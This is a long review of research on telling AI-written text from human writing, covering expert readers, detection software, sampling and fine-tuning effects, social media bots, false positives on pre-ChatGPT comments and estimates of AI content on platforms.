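Four people who rarely used AI, or used it only for other tasks, judged the first batch. They caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 52% of the human-written ones, with an average confidence of 4 out of 5. Five experts judged all 300 articles. Their majority vote was wrong once, on an article by o1-pro. The table compares that vote with detection software on the same articles.

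| Judge | All 300: AI caught / human wrongly flagged | Disguised o1-pro batch |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 99.3% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Pangram, version trained on disguised text | 99.3% / 2.7% | 96.7% / 10% |
| Pangram, standard version | 98% / 2% | 90% / 6.7% |
| GPTZero | 85.3% / 0.7% | 46.7% / 3.3% |
| Binoculars, more permissive threshold | 66.7% / 1.3% | 6.7% / 0% |

Standard Pangram's 2% false positive rate comes from three articles out of 150, so chance could explain the difference between its rate and the experts'. By the 3/n rule, the experts' true false positive rate could also be as high as 2%. The newest model in the test dates from late 2024, so the test does not measure how well the same readers would identify text from late-2026 chatbots.

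Russell and colleagues chose their experts by testing them, which matters as much as the experts' score. One of the five people in a pilot study did almost perfectly. The researchers then recruited ten more people with similar backgrounds and gave them five articles that most of the pilot group had misjudged. Five recruits passed, and four of those went on to judge at least 90% of the first batch correctly. So only four of the ten frequent AI users with editing or writing experience qualified, although five difficult articles are a harsh test. Because the first batch was also used for selection, accuracy on the other four batches is a fairer measure.

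Voting hides large differences between individuals. On average, each expert wrongly flagged 5.6% of human articles. If their errors were independent, at least three of the five would wrongly flag the same article for only about one in 600 human articles. In the disguised batch, individual experts caught 74% of AI articles on average, while the vote caught all of them. One expert took contractions and slang as signs of human writing and caught none of the 30. Another, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on words typical of AI text, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch.

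Russell and colleagues paid about $2.82 per reading, so a five-reader vote cost around $14 per article. Each reader got through 8 to 12 articles an hour. As a cheaper substitute, they compiled the experts' clues into a guidebook and gave it to GPT-4o. At its best, this detector caught 78% of AI articles and wrongly flagged 10.7% of human ones, but it caught only one of the 30 disguised articles.

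### How much depends on the genre

Ramos's review allows a comparison across genres, mostly with professionals who know the genre but have no special experience with AI prose.

| Texts | Readers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Half-marathon training plans | 6 athletes and coaches | 67% |
| Personal statements, medical school | 17 admissions committee members | 56% |
| Personal statements, physical therapy | 2 raters of applicants | 97% and 99% |
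| Excerpts in the style of German theses | 63 lecturers | 57% on AI, 64% on human |
| Surgical manuscripts of about 2,500 words | 20 surgeons | 54% |
| School essays | 60 trainee teachers | 49.9% |
| Restaurant reviews | 151 consumers | 53.2% |
| Stories in Hungarian | 576 adults | 66% |

Accuracy on personal statements differed by about 40 percentage points between two studies. The admissions committee was wrong nearly half the time, while the two physical therapy raters were almost always right. The studies used different texts, so differences between the readers may not explain the whole gap. The 67% accuracy for training plans is too uncertain to show a genre effect, because with six readers the true figure could be anywhere from about 30% to 90%. The surgeons scored only 54% despite having 2,500 words to read.

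Ramos's review counts only two of 24 results on text as clearly above chance. That count understates what skilled individuals can do, because the review calculates uncertainty from the number of readers and ignores how many texts each one judged. Under that method, even a perfect score from two readers is compatible with a true accuracy of 34%. One of the two clear results came from a conversation study with 21 participants, who identified an AI partner 85% of the time when warned that they might meet one and 52% of the time otherwise.

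Genre has a clearer effect when readers are skilled. Wang and colleagues had 19 native speakers trained in language technology judge texts, mostly presented in pairs, in nine languages. Their average accuracy was 87.6%. Several readers scored close to 100% on news. In Vietnamese, one reader scored 80.3% on news, while accuracy in a test on Wikipedia articles was 50.7%. The researchers attribute the lower Wikipedia score to the large amount of Wikipedia text in the models' training data. When they rewrote the prompts to correct faults readers had described, average accuracy fell to 72.5%.

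### Clues that fit in a short post

Russell and colleagues sorted the experts' explanations by type of clue. The last column shows how much text each type seems to require.

| Clue | Share of explanations | Text needed |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured words and phrases, such as "crucial" and "testament" | 53.1% | A sentence |
| Sentence patterns, such as constant lists of three | 35.9% | Several paragraphs, because one example is ordinary |
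| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | A sentence for a slip, much more for a lack of slips |
| Originality | 23.7% | Usually a paragraph or more |
| Quotations that all sound alike | 22.3% | Several quotations |
| Clarity and flow | 19.5% | Several paragraphs |

Wang and colleagues' readers also relied on specific details. Human writers gave more exact figures, names, places and dates, and their texts varied more in length and structure. A lack of names is suspicious in a page of news but normal in two sentences.

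Short posts can contain the words that AI models favour, but most will not. Suppose a model writes "crucial" once every 200 words and people write it once every 2,000. In posts of 30 words, about 14% of AI posts and 1.5% of human posts would contain it. If 5% of posts are AI-written, a post with the word would have only a one-in-three chance of being AI-written, and a reader who relies on the word would miss 86% of the AI posts. In articles of 700 words, 97% of the AI articles and 30% of the human ones would contain it, so the reader would have to count occurrences and combine them with other clues. Favoured words also misled the experts, who mentioned vocabulary in 31% of their explanations for wrongly flagging human articles.

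There is little direct evidence on how well skilled readers identify short AI-generated texts. Russell and colleagues explicitly make no claim about social media posts. In a test by Wang and colleagues, a student with research experience in AI text detection judged 900 Arabic tweets one at a time and scored 50.1%. The student called most tweets in the Gulf dialect human, and so correctly identified 81% of the human ones but only 27% of those by GPT-4o. Results from one person reading four dialects cannot establish how well experts do on short posts, but they are consistent with the idea that experts' main clues are harder to find in short texts.

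Survey answers gave human raters more clues. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared raters' suspicions with automatic warning signs. Both flagged about 24 participants, while the raters alone suspected six others and the automatic signs alone flagged 11. Nobody knows for certain which participants used AI. The paper suggests that the raters did well mainly because current users make little effort to disguise their answers.

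### Readers who suspect a book

People outside experiments rarely learn whether their suspicions are right. Dibia's study, published in September 2026, examined 863 critical reviews (one to three stars) of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found 38 that appeared to accuse the book of being AI-written, though two of these turned out not to. Accusations appeared in 13 of 37 critical reviews (35%) of books about generative AI and in less than 6% of those in every other category.

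Of the 36 real accusations, seven offered no evidence. Eight pointed mainly to prose style, seven to shallow content and four to poor writing. Another seven cited evidence that did not require judging the prose, such as AI-generated pictures or an author who did not seem to exist. At least two accusations were false, because they concerned books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT. Dibia could not check the rest, so the study gives no accuracy rate.

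Reviewers were more likely to blame AI for a book's faults when the book was about AI. Among reviewers who strongly complained of shallow content, 13% also blamed AI when the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% when it was about history, gardening or self-help. Some reviewers treated bad grammar as a sign of AI, whereas Russell and colleagues' experts associated AI with flawless grammar. Several reviewers may accuse the same book only because they share an assumption. Of the eight books with two or more accusations, four had supporting evidence, such as AI-generated images or an untraceable author.

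In computer security, all six accusations concerned study guides for certification exams. These guides follow the exam's published objectives and are formulaic by design, whoever writes them.

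## Experiments on text quality

In experiments, software detects AI text most easily when the text follows a model's usual patterns, which both admired and clumsy writing can do. Reviewers who accuse a badly written book of being AI-generated instead take poor writing as a sign of AI. The effect of quality on detection depends on which aspect of quality changes and whether software or a person is judging.

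### Sampling settings in GPT-2

In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Duckworth and colleagues (2019) changed only how GPT-2 sampled each token from its probabilities. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and gives nearly all of them some probability, though most are unsuitable at any given point in a sentence. If the unsuitable tokens together hold 5% of the probability, a model that samples without restriction picks one about ten times in a 192-token passage, and each bad pick can take the sentence in a strange direction.

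Two common settings cut off this tail. Top-k sampling allows only the k most likely tokens, 40 in this experiment. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, allows the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, here 96%.

For each setting, the researchers trained a separate classifier on about 250,000 GPT-2 passages and an equal number from web pages. They also showed passages to university students who had first worked through ten examples as a group. The table gives accuracy on 192-token passages, where guessing would score 50%.

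| Setting | Classifier | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, 40 tokens | 88% | 64% |
| Nucleus, 96% | 81% | 77% |
| No restriction | 79% | 71% |

Top-k text was the hardest for the students to identify and the easiest for the software. The students judged only 50 AI passages per setting, so the gap between their scores of 77% and 71% may be due to chance.

People noticed mistakes of meaning. Readers correctly identified one GPT-2 passage, which described Atlanta as the "information hub of the nation's capital", as machine-written. Top-k prevents many such mistakes because the model can never choose a very unlikely word. Human writers do choose unlikely words, so a text with too few of them has unusual word counts. Ippolito and colleagues found that the 500 most common first tokens began 80% of top-k passages, while it took at least 1,100 to cover 80% of human passages. No reader would notice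 that difference, but a program that counted tokens and ignored their order was 79% accurate on top-k text, compared with about 60% for the other two settings.

The classifiers had mostly learned to recognize traces of the sampling setting used to generate their training passages. A classifier trained on top-k passages was right 44% of the time on unrestricted ones, which is worse than guessing, but the classifier trained on nucleus passages was right 78% to 81% of the time on top-k, nucleus and unrestricted passages.

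### Randomness in a later model

In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) studied the same question on a larger scale with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They took 2,000 human texts from 11 genres and generated a counterpart to each under 37 settings.

Perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, averaged 14.3 for the human texts. The AI texts averaged 2.6 at a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely tokens. They averaged 11.1 at 0.9, 38 at 1.0 and more than 14,000 at 1.3, by which point much of the output was nonsense. The best match to human perplexity therefore lies between 0.9 and 1.0.

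Many detectors that need no training assume that human text is more surprising than AI text. Dubois and colleagues found that changing only the generation settings could take a detector's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.01, which means that its scores still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but in the wrong order. Very random text would probably have this effect on a detector that looks only for low perplexity. A detector that flagged both unusually predictable and unusually surprising text could catch very random text as well.

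The GPT-2 result therefore still holds for carelessly chosen settings, where a reader can spot gibberish that some software classifies as human. It matters less for people who use an ordinary chatbot window, because the company chooses the settings and keeps the text fluent. Their text resembles the top-k passages, which people found convincing but software detected easily. An experiment on fiction shows how much readers' judgments and software results can differ.

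### Fiction from prompted and fine-tuned models

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. Nearly all the writers came from leading American creative writing programmes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers: 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain.

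The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut each author's books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage, and trained that author's copy to reproduce the passage from the description. The median cost was $81 per author.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage and how often Pangram flagged the AI text. The shares for prompted models were calculated from the odds ratios in the paper.

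| AI passages | Readers | Chose AI for quality | Chose AI for likeness to the author | Flagged by Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Expert writers | 27% | 29% | 97% |
| Prompted | General readers | 57% | 51% | 97% |
| Fine-tuned | Expert writers | 58% | 74% | 3% |
| Fine-tuned | General readers | 70% | 80% | 3% |

Pangram flagged none of the human passages. GPTZero caught 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones.

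Experts rejected nearly three in four of the prompted AI passages, while general readers preferred them to the work of trained writers. Pangram identified almost all of them as AI-generated, so its success can't depend on any standard of quality that both groups share. It also classified every human passage as human, including those judged worse than an AI passage. Fine-tuning raised general readers' preference for AI by 13 percentage points and lowered Pangram's detection rate by 94, so its main effect was to make the text less like ordinary chatbot prose.

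Expert readers tended to like prompted passages less when the AI detector Pangram gave them higher scores, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that link. After fine-tuning, the contribution of clichés was too small to distinguish from zero. General readers were much less sensitive to the features Pangram detected.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined the reasons judges gave for their choices. Lay judges mostly praised flow, organisation and clarity, while experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. Chatbots produce clear, well-organised prose by default, so readers who value those qualities will often prefer the text that is easiest for a classifier to identify.

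Fine-tuning changed both the quality and the style of the passages, so this experiment can't fully separate their effects. Evidence from non-literary writing suggests that style made the difference. Dawkins and colleagues' readers were also worse at identifying AI tweets when the model had been trained on real tweets, which generally have little literary merit.

The detection result for fine-tuned text also comes from only 30 passages, one from each fine-tuned model. Pangram flagged one of them, so its true detection rate on such text could be as high as about 17%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Pangram has released new versions since the test. Developers could also train a detector on fine-tuned output, although they would need examples in many authors' styles.

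### Plot as evidence

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that good AI fiction can be detected even if fine-tuning removes its verbal habits, because a story also contains choices about plot, time and character that survive a change of wording.

A model inferred a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then each wrote a story from every prompt. The collection has 61,608 stories averaging about 4,750 words.

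To find features that separate the sources, the researchers had GPT-5.1 summarize the events, characters, settings and timelines of 600 of the stories in a structured form. GPT-5.1 then compared the versions written from the same prompt, which produced 304 questions with fixed answers, such as how often the story jumps in time. Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions for every story, and the researchers trained a classifier on the answers. To test the plot separately from the style, they removed 47 questions that depended on the prose.

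They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for human and AI stories. An F1 score combines the share of a classifier's labels that are correct with the share of cases it finds.

| What the classifier used | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Narrative features | 93.2% |
| Style features | 85.8% |
| Both | 96.0% |
| The 30 strongest narrative features | 84.8% |
| The raw text (ModernBERT, a trained language model) | 99.9% |
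| The raw text (Binoculars) | 55.9% |
| Word count alone | 55.9% |

The narrator explained the theme in 77% of AI stories and 52% of human stories. AI stories more often lacked subplots (79% against 57%) and conveyed emotion mainly through bodily sensations (81% against 38%), such as a tightening chest instead of the word "afraid". Human stories more often named real books or authors, jumped in time and left the protagonist's choices morally ambiguous.

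No single feature reliably shows whether a story is AI-written. If half of a set of stories are AI-written, a story whose narrator explains the theme has a 60% chance of being AI-written, and one that relies on bodily sensations has a 68% chance. The classifier is accurate because it combines many such clues, so it needs a long text. A passage of a few hundred words seldom has room for a subplot or a flashback.

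The narrative classifier could still have used length to tell the stories apart, because the human stories were longer, with a median of 4,973 words in the test set against 3,355 for the AI stories. Russell and colleagues selected 1,377 AI stories to match the lengths of the 1,377 human ones, and the classifier also scored 93.2% on this matched set. When they split the set into short, medium and long stories, it scored 91.6%, 94.3% and 93.7%.

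They also tested whether editing makes AI-generated stories harder to identify. Gemini rewrote 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, purple prose, needless explanation and other common faults. The narrative classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%, because the editing didn't change the plots.

These results only partly answer the claim about good fiction. All the AI stories came from models given ordinary prompts, and no reader rated the stories for merit. For such stories, a classifier that read at most 512 tokens of each was already almost perfect, so plot evidence would matter most where someone has disguised the prose. The study included no stories from models fine-tuned on an author's books. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, the prompts supplied the content of the original authors' passages, and an AI that writes prose for a person's plot leaves much less narrative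 evidence than one that invents the plot.

The narrative classifier would also be a poor basis for accusing an author. Its average error rate over human and AI stories was about 7%. If 5% of stories were AI-written, and the classifier caught 93% of those but wrongly flagged 7% of human stories, only about 41% of its flags would be correct. Even a human-written traditional fable shares several features with AI stories, since it has one plot line, a stated moral and no flashbacks.

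### Small models and repetitive text

People often call low-quality AI text produced in bulk "slop". Much of it probably comes from ordinary prompts, which makes it easier for classifiers to identify. Russell and colleagues report that Pangram flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published Amazon novels as largely AI-generated.

A mass producer might also save money by using a small model, which tends to write worse. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) compared two open-weight models that imitated real Reddit and Telegram users. Gemma-3n-E4B has about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Qwen3-235B has 235 billion. The table gives AUROCs on single messages.

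| Detector | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Classifier trained on another collection of social media posts | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Best classifier trained on the study's own messages | 0.98 | 0.96 |

All nine detectors tested in *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) did better on the smaller model's messages. The gap nearly disappeared for the classifier trained on messages from both models, so a detector trained on the models it faces may gain little when an adversary uses a smaller one. Size may explain only part of the gap, because the two models also come from different companies, Google and Alibaba, which train them differently. For eight of the nine detectors, the choice of model affected performance more than any of the study's alterations to the text.

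In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) had models ranging from 135 million to 70 billion parameters rewrite existing texts while adding a watermark. The larger models preserved meaning better, but the smaller ones left a stronger watermark because their word choices had more entropy. This held even for code, where the need for correct output leaves little freedom. However, a spammer who runs a small open-weight model has no reason to turn the watermark on.

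Repetition helps classifiers detect AI text but hinders watermark detectors. Cautious sampling settings make a model repeat itself. In Dubois and colleagues' data, human texts ran for about 95 words on average before the share of different words fell below 72%, compared with only 28 words for AI texts generated at a temperature of 0.5. These AI texts also had very low perplexity, and many classifiers detect such texts easily. Dubois and colleagues cite a similar result from the RAID benchmark, where text from a model that always chose the most likely token was easier to detect than randomly sampled text. For a watermark detector, however, repeated wording adds almost no evidence.

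Published tests may underrepresent the worst text because researchers clean their data. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) reports finding AI samples with repeated phrases or long runs of blank space, probably from weaker models at high temperatures, and cleaning them before use. This is sensible for training a detector on normal prose, but it doesn't show how the detector would treat the raw output of a badly configured spam program. A simple filter for repeated phrases could block such output without determining whether AI wrote it.

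### Errors, slang and damaged text

Spelling mistakes probably do little to increase a human writer's risk of being falsely accused by detectors that measure predictability, because these detectors treat unlikely words as a sign of human writing, and misspelled words are unlikely. A test of synonyms by Shill and Nandi indirectly supports this. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human texts, then replaced about a fifth of the words in each text with synonyms, which are usually less likely than the original words. The zero-shot detectors flagged at most 0.3% of the altered human texts.

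By the same reasoning, typing errors should help AI text escape those detectors. When Shill and Nandi put synonyms into AI texts, Binoculars' detection rate fell from 74% to 30%. The rates of two classifiers trained on examples fell less, from 24% to 16% and from 23% to 17%, but these classifiers had already missed most of the AI texts. Unlike a synonym, a typing error produces a word that is not in the dictionary, which a trained classifier could learn to ignore or correct before classifying the text.

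Invisible characters can cause detectors to misclassify human writing more often than visible mistakes do. Text copied between programs sometimes contains zero-width characters, which don't show on the screen but change how software divides the text into tokens. When Shill and Nandi inserted such characters into human texts, a simple log-likelihood detector flagged 98% of them as AI-generated and Binoculars flagged 62%. Deleting the characters first brought the log-likelihood detector's rate back to 1%. Visible formatting faults also mislead people. In the GPT-2 experiment, the human passages that students mistook for machine writing often contained faults left over from web pages.

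Polishing a text, like adding errors to it, can change a detector's score. *Style as a Confound* (2026) found that professional editing by humans was associated with changes in the detector scores of human-written academic papers. The study didn't include AI-written papers edited the same way, so it can't show whether such editing makes human and AI writing harder to tell apart.

Slang and contractions mislead readers who expect AI to write formally, and they misled even one of the experts in the earlier test on articles. The effect of slang or mistakes on a watermark depends on who introduces them. If a user asks a chatbot for a careless, misspelled message, the model chooses the misspelled tokens, so they can carry the watermark. Mistakes that the user adds afterwards weaken it, as any other edit does.

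### Effects on the three methods

In the table, "easier" and "harder" refer to identifying AI text that has the property. "Probably" marks an inference from how the method works or from related tests.

| Property of the AI text | Watermark | Classifier | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, ordinary chatbot style | Little effect | Easier | Harder for most people, easier for experienced AI users |
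| Style learned from one author's books | Probably little effect, if the provider marks the model | Much harder | Probably harder |
| Small model | Easier, if marked | Easier | Probably easier, because of mistakes in meaning |
| Repetitive wording | Harder | Usually easier | Probably easier |
| Nonsense from very random sampling | Probably easier, if marked | Harder for detectors that look only for predictable text | Easier |
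| Typing errors added afterwards | Harder | Probably harder for detectors that measure predictability | Harder for readers who expect AI to be flawless |

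## Social media posts

Many posts and comments are short, informal and full of slang, all of which made detection harder in the experiments on quality. Most are also too short for the European Code to require a watermark, so moderators usually have to rely on classifiers. A classifier can do well even on messages of about eight words if it was trained on the same kind of AI posts it has to classify. Its accuracy often drops sharply on posts from another source, and moderators seldom know what produced a suspicious post.

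### Detectors trained on social media

*MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) contains 472,097 texts in 22 languages from Telegram, Twitter, Gab, Discord and WhatsApp. About 58,000 are human messages from before 2022. Seven language models each paraphrased every human message, then paraphrased the result twice more, and the final version was included as the AI text. The researchers tested 17 detectors on messages that none of the detectors had been trained on.

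| Kind of detector | Number tested | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on MultiSocial | 7 | 0.95 to 0.98 |
| Zero-shot, such as Binoculars | 5 | 0.72 to 0.75 |
| Trained by others on other texts | 5 | 0.35 to 0.76 |

A detector that OpenAI built for GPT-2 had an AUROC of 0.35, which is worse than guessing. It tended to rate the human messages as more machine-like than the AI ones.

Detectors did best on Discord messages, although these were the shortest, with a median of nine words. Detectors did worst on posts from Gab, a network known for hate speech, and the researchers suspect that its vulgar language confused them. The paraphrasing method may explain the Discord result. In a pilot test, the number of character changes between an original and its third paraphrase averaged almost six times the original's length, so many of the paraphrases must have been far longer than the messages they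 replaced. A classifier could easily recognise a nine-word chat message that a model had stretched into several sentences.

Classifiers trained only on Discord messages had an average AUROC of 0.82 on tweets, while those trained only on Telegram messages reached 0.95. Macko and colleagues suggest that Telegram messages vary more in length and form, which would help a classifier work on other platforms.

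### Length and conversational context

Trokhymovych and colleagues, who compared text from a small and a large model, designed their collection to be harder to classify than a set of paraphrases. Their models imitated 6,326 real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. Each model received the thread a user had answered and a description of that user based on past conversations, then wrote a reply about as long as the real one. The table gives AUROCs by message length.

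| Detector | Under 50 characters | 50 to 150 | Over 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the study's own messages | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Trained on MultiSocial | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Binoculars | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Every detector in the table improved with length, but the training data made a larger difference. The classifier trained on the study's own messages did better on texts under 50 characters (about eight words) than the other two did on texts over 150. The MultiSocial classifier scored 0.97 on its own collection, so it probably learned features of the paraphrases that the imitations lacked.

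An AUROC of 0.92 is too low for a confident verdict on a single message. If scores for human and AI messages follow normal distributions of equal width, a detector with that AUROC catches about 37% of AI messages at a 1% false positive rate. One with an AUROC of 0.99 catches about 83%.

The difference between platforms was small. The best classifier scored 0.98 on Reddit and 0.95 on Telegram, where messages are usually shorter, while Binoculars did slightly better on Telegram than on Reddit. The best classifier's AUROC was 0.73 in Chinese and at least 0.93 in each of the other 16 languages.

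For half of the imitations, the model was also given the five most similar threads the user had taken part in. These examples lowered the best classifier's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.95 and the MultiSocial classifier's from 0.75 to 0.66. Examples let a model copy habits that a general description leaves out. For example, real messages contained 14 times as many links as imitations written without examples, but less than five times as many as imitations written with them.

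### Tweets from fine-tuned models

An operator can also train the model on real posts. Dawkins and colleagues argue that paraphrasing existing posts is an unrealistic test, because someone running a campaign wants posts that take a chosen position. They collected 11,000 human tweets from before March 2022 on 11 divisive topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. GPT-4o summarised the topic and stance of each tweet, and four models then wrote new tweets from the summaries. This method and several other ways of prompting produced 505,159 AI tweets.

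The researchers also fine-tuned each model on 800 or 2,000 unrelated tweets from 2019, which took ten minutes to about three hours and cost 3 cents to $26 per model. The table shows accuracy on GPT-4o's tweets before and after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples. Humans wrote half of the tweets in each test, so guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Ordinary GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on tweets from the same model | 99.9% | 71.6% |
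| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Binoculars | 56.9% | 49.9% |

The 71.6% is optimistic, because a moderator would need thousands of labelled tweets from the operator's private model to train such a classifier. A classifier trained only on ordinary GPT-4o tweets was right 50.5% of the time on the fine-tuned ones. One trained on tweets from a similar model, GPT-4o fine-tuned on 800 of the tweets instead of 2,000, was right 69.4% of the time.

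Stricter thresholds made the results much worse. At a 1% false positive rate, classifiers caught as few as 12.9% of tweets from fine-tuned models, even when trained on text from the model that generated them. None of the ready-made detectors caught more than 5%.

Fine-tuning removed many of the traits that make chatbot text recognizable. Ordinary GPT-4o tweets averaged about 210 characters, compared with 140 for human tweets and 150 for fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned models also swore about as often as people did, although their training tweets had passed OpenAI's content filter. The workers described earlier, who judged these tweets, were right only 54% of the time.

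The fine-tuned models were bad at inventing believable links and mentions of other users. The researchers removed both from all the tweets before testing, reasoning that an operator could add them separately. A moderator might therefore catch a careless operator more easily than the table suggests.

Trokhymovych and colleagues doubt that many bot operators will fine-tune models to impersonate people, because of the computing cost. That is reasonable if each fake account needs its own model, but Dawkins and colleagues trained one model on tweets from many people, and a single $26 copy could write for any number of accounts.

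### False positives on posts from before ChatGPT

In these experiments, researchers knew which posts were AI-generated because they had made them. *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* (Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on old posts instead, without generating any. No widely available model could write convincing comments before OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, so if a detector flags a comment from before that year, the flag is almost certainly an error.

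The reported results are for comments from 2019, so GPT-2 might have written a few, but far too few to affect the figures much. All the comments were longer than 50 tokens, because the detectors had made even more errors on shorter ones. The table shows the share of comments each detector flagged.

| Comments | RADAR | RAIDAR | Ghostbuster | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats subreddit | 62.5% | 17.9% | 13.3% | 15.2% |
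| Republican subreddit | 40.0% | 11.2% | 18.1% | 14.6% |
| BlackPeopleTwitter subreddit | 72.9% | 8.7% | 12.5% | 21.4% |
| CNN on YouTube | 66.0% | 13.9% | 17.3% | not reported |
| MSNBC on YouTube | 69.2% | 16.9% | 21.4% | not reported |
| Fox News on YouTube | 65.6% | 14.8% | 18.6% | not reported |

RADAR is a classifier trained against a paraphrasing program. RAIDAR asks a language model to rewrite the text and counts the changes, on the theory that a model changes AI prose less than human prose. Ghostbuster combines word probabilities from several weaker models. Dutta and colleagues had set RAIDAR and Ghostbuster to a 1% false positive rate on benchmark texts, but on social media the two detectors' false positive rates were roughly 9% to 21%.

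Dutta and colleagues conclude that detectors flag liberal discussion slightly more often than conservative discussion. The clearest evidence is from RADAR, whose flag rate was 22 points higher for the Democratic subreddit than for the Republican one. RAIDAR's gap of almost 7 points also exceeds the margin of error. Binoculars flagged the two subreddits at almost the same rate, and Ghostbuster flagged the Republican one more often. On YouTube, RAIDAR and Ghostbuster flagged comments on Fox News more often than those on CNN, but this is weak evidence about political bias because viewers of any political opinion can comment on a news channel's videos.

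Detectors can also flag one community's posts more often than another's because the posts differ in length, subject or formality. The gap would still be harmful, since a platform that removed flagged posts would remove a larger share of that community's posts.

Some detectors made more errors on comments about LGBTQ people. Ghostbuster flagged 27% to 30% of them as AI-generated, compared with 17% to 21% of general comments on the same channels. RADAR and Binoculars flagged text from the BlackPeopleTwitter subreddit more often than text from either party's subreddit, while RAIDAR and Ghostbuster flagged it less often.

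The researchers reduced RAIDAR's errors by retraining it with its most confident false positives added to the training data and labelled as human. Its false positive rate on Fox News comments fell from 14.8% to 9.3%, but on MSNBC comments it fell only from 16.9% to 15.3%.

The audit did not include Pangram or GPTZero. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, both had very low false positive rates on pre-ChatGPT essays, but those essays were longer and more formal than comments. A platform could repeat the audit on its own old comments before relying on either tool.

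### Estimating how much of a platform is AI-written

A detector that is unreliable on single posts can still be useful for estimating the share of AI posts on a platform. The researcher does not need to know which flags are wrong, only how many to expect. If b is the true share of AI posts, the detector flags

q = bD + (1 − b)F

where D is the detection rate and F the false positive rate. Solving for b gives

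b = (q − F) / (D − F)

The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates the share of posts that are AI-generated from the share a detector flags, adjusting for the detector's error rates. If a detector catches 80% of AI posts, wrongly flags 5% of human posts, and flags 8% of all posts, the estimated share of AI posts is (8 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 4%.

In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024), Sun, Zhang and colleagues ran a classifier on about 2.4 million posts from Medium, Quora and Reddit. They trained it partly on posts from those platforms and measured its false positive rate on human-written texts from each. The last column of the table shows the results after the correction, assuming a detection rate of 97%.

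| Platform | Flagged in January 2022 | Flagged at the end | False positive rate | Corrected share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (October 2024) | 1.8% | 37.0% | 1.8% | 37% |
| Quora (October 2024) | 2.1% | about 20% | 1.4% | about 19% |
| Reddit (July 2024) | 1.3% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The share of posts flagged as AI-generated on Medium rose quickly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. On Quora, the share peaked at 39% in August 2023 and then declined. On Reddit, correcting for false positives removes more than two-thirds of the flags. The corrected Reddit figure is uncertain because the classifier flagged only 1.3% of comments in January 2022, less than its measured false positive rate. If the false positive rate were 1.3%, the corrected share in July 2024 would be 1.2%.

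Missed AI posts matter more where AI posts are common. If the classifier caught only 70% of the AI articles on Medium, AI's share of articles there in October 2024 would be 52%, not 37%. Nobody can measure that detection rate directly, because there is no reliable list of the AI articles on Medium.

The estimates also leave out short posts. Sun and colleagues excluded texts under 150 characters because detection accuracy was about 94% on those and above 98% on longer ones. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, set a minimum of 250 tokens for their study of 51 subreddits from 2022 to 2024, which kept about a quarter of the comments. They counted a comment as AI only if the detector gave it a probability of at least 99%. The highest monthly share of AI comments was 1.3% in the politics subreddit and 8.5% in the teenagers subreddit.

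La Cava and colleagues describe members of the teenagers subreddit as early adopters because the share of posts flagged as AI-generated was high throughout the study. But the study begins 11 months before ChatGPT's release. If the share was already high in early 2022, the detector is more likely mistaking teenagers' writing for AI-generated text. Subtracting each subreddit's pre-ChatGPT rate would help to separate early adoption from detector error.

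The correction becomes unstable when the detection rate D and the false positive rate F are close together. Suppose a detector catches 5% of AI comments, wrongly flags 2% of human ones, and runs on a platform with no AI comments. A researcher who assumes a false positive rate of 1% would estimate that 25% of comments are AI-written.

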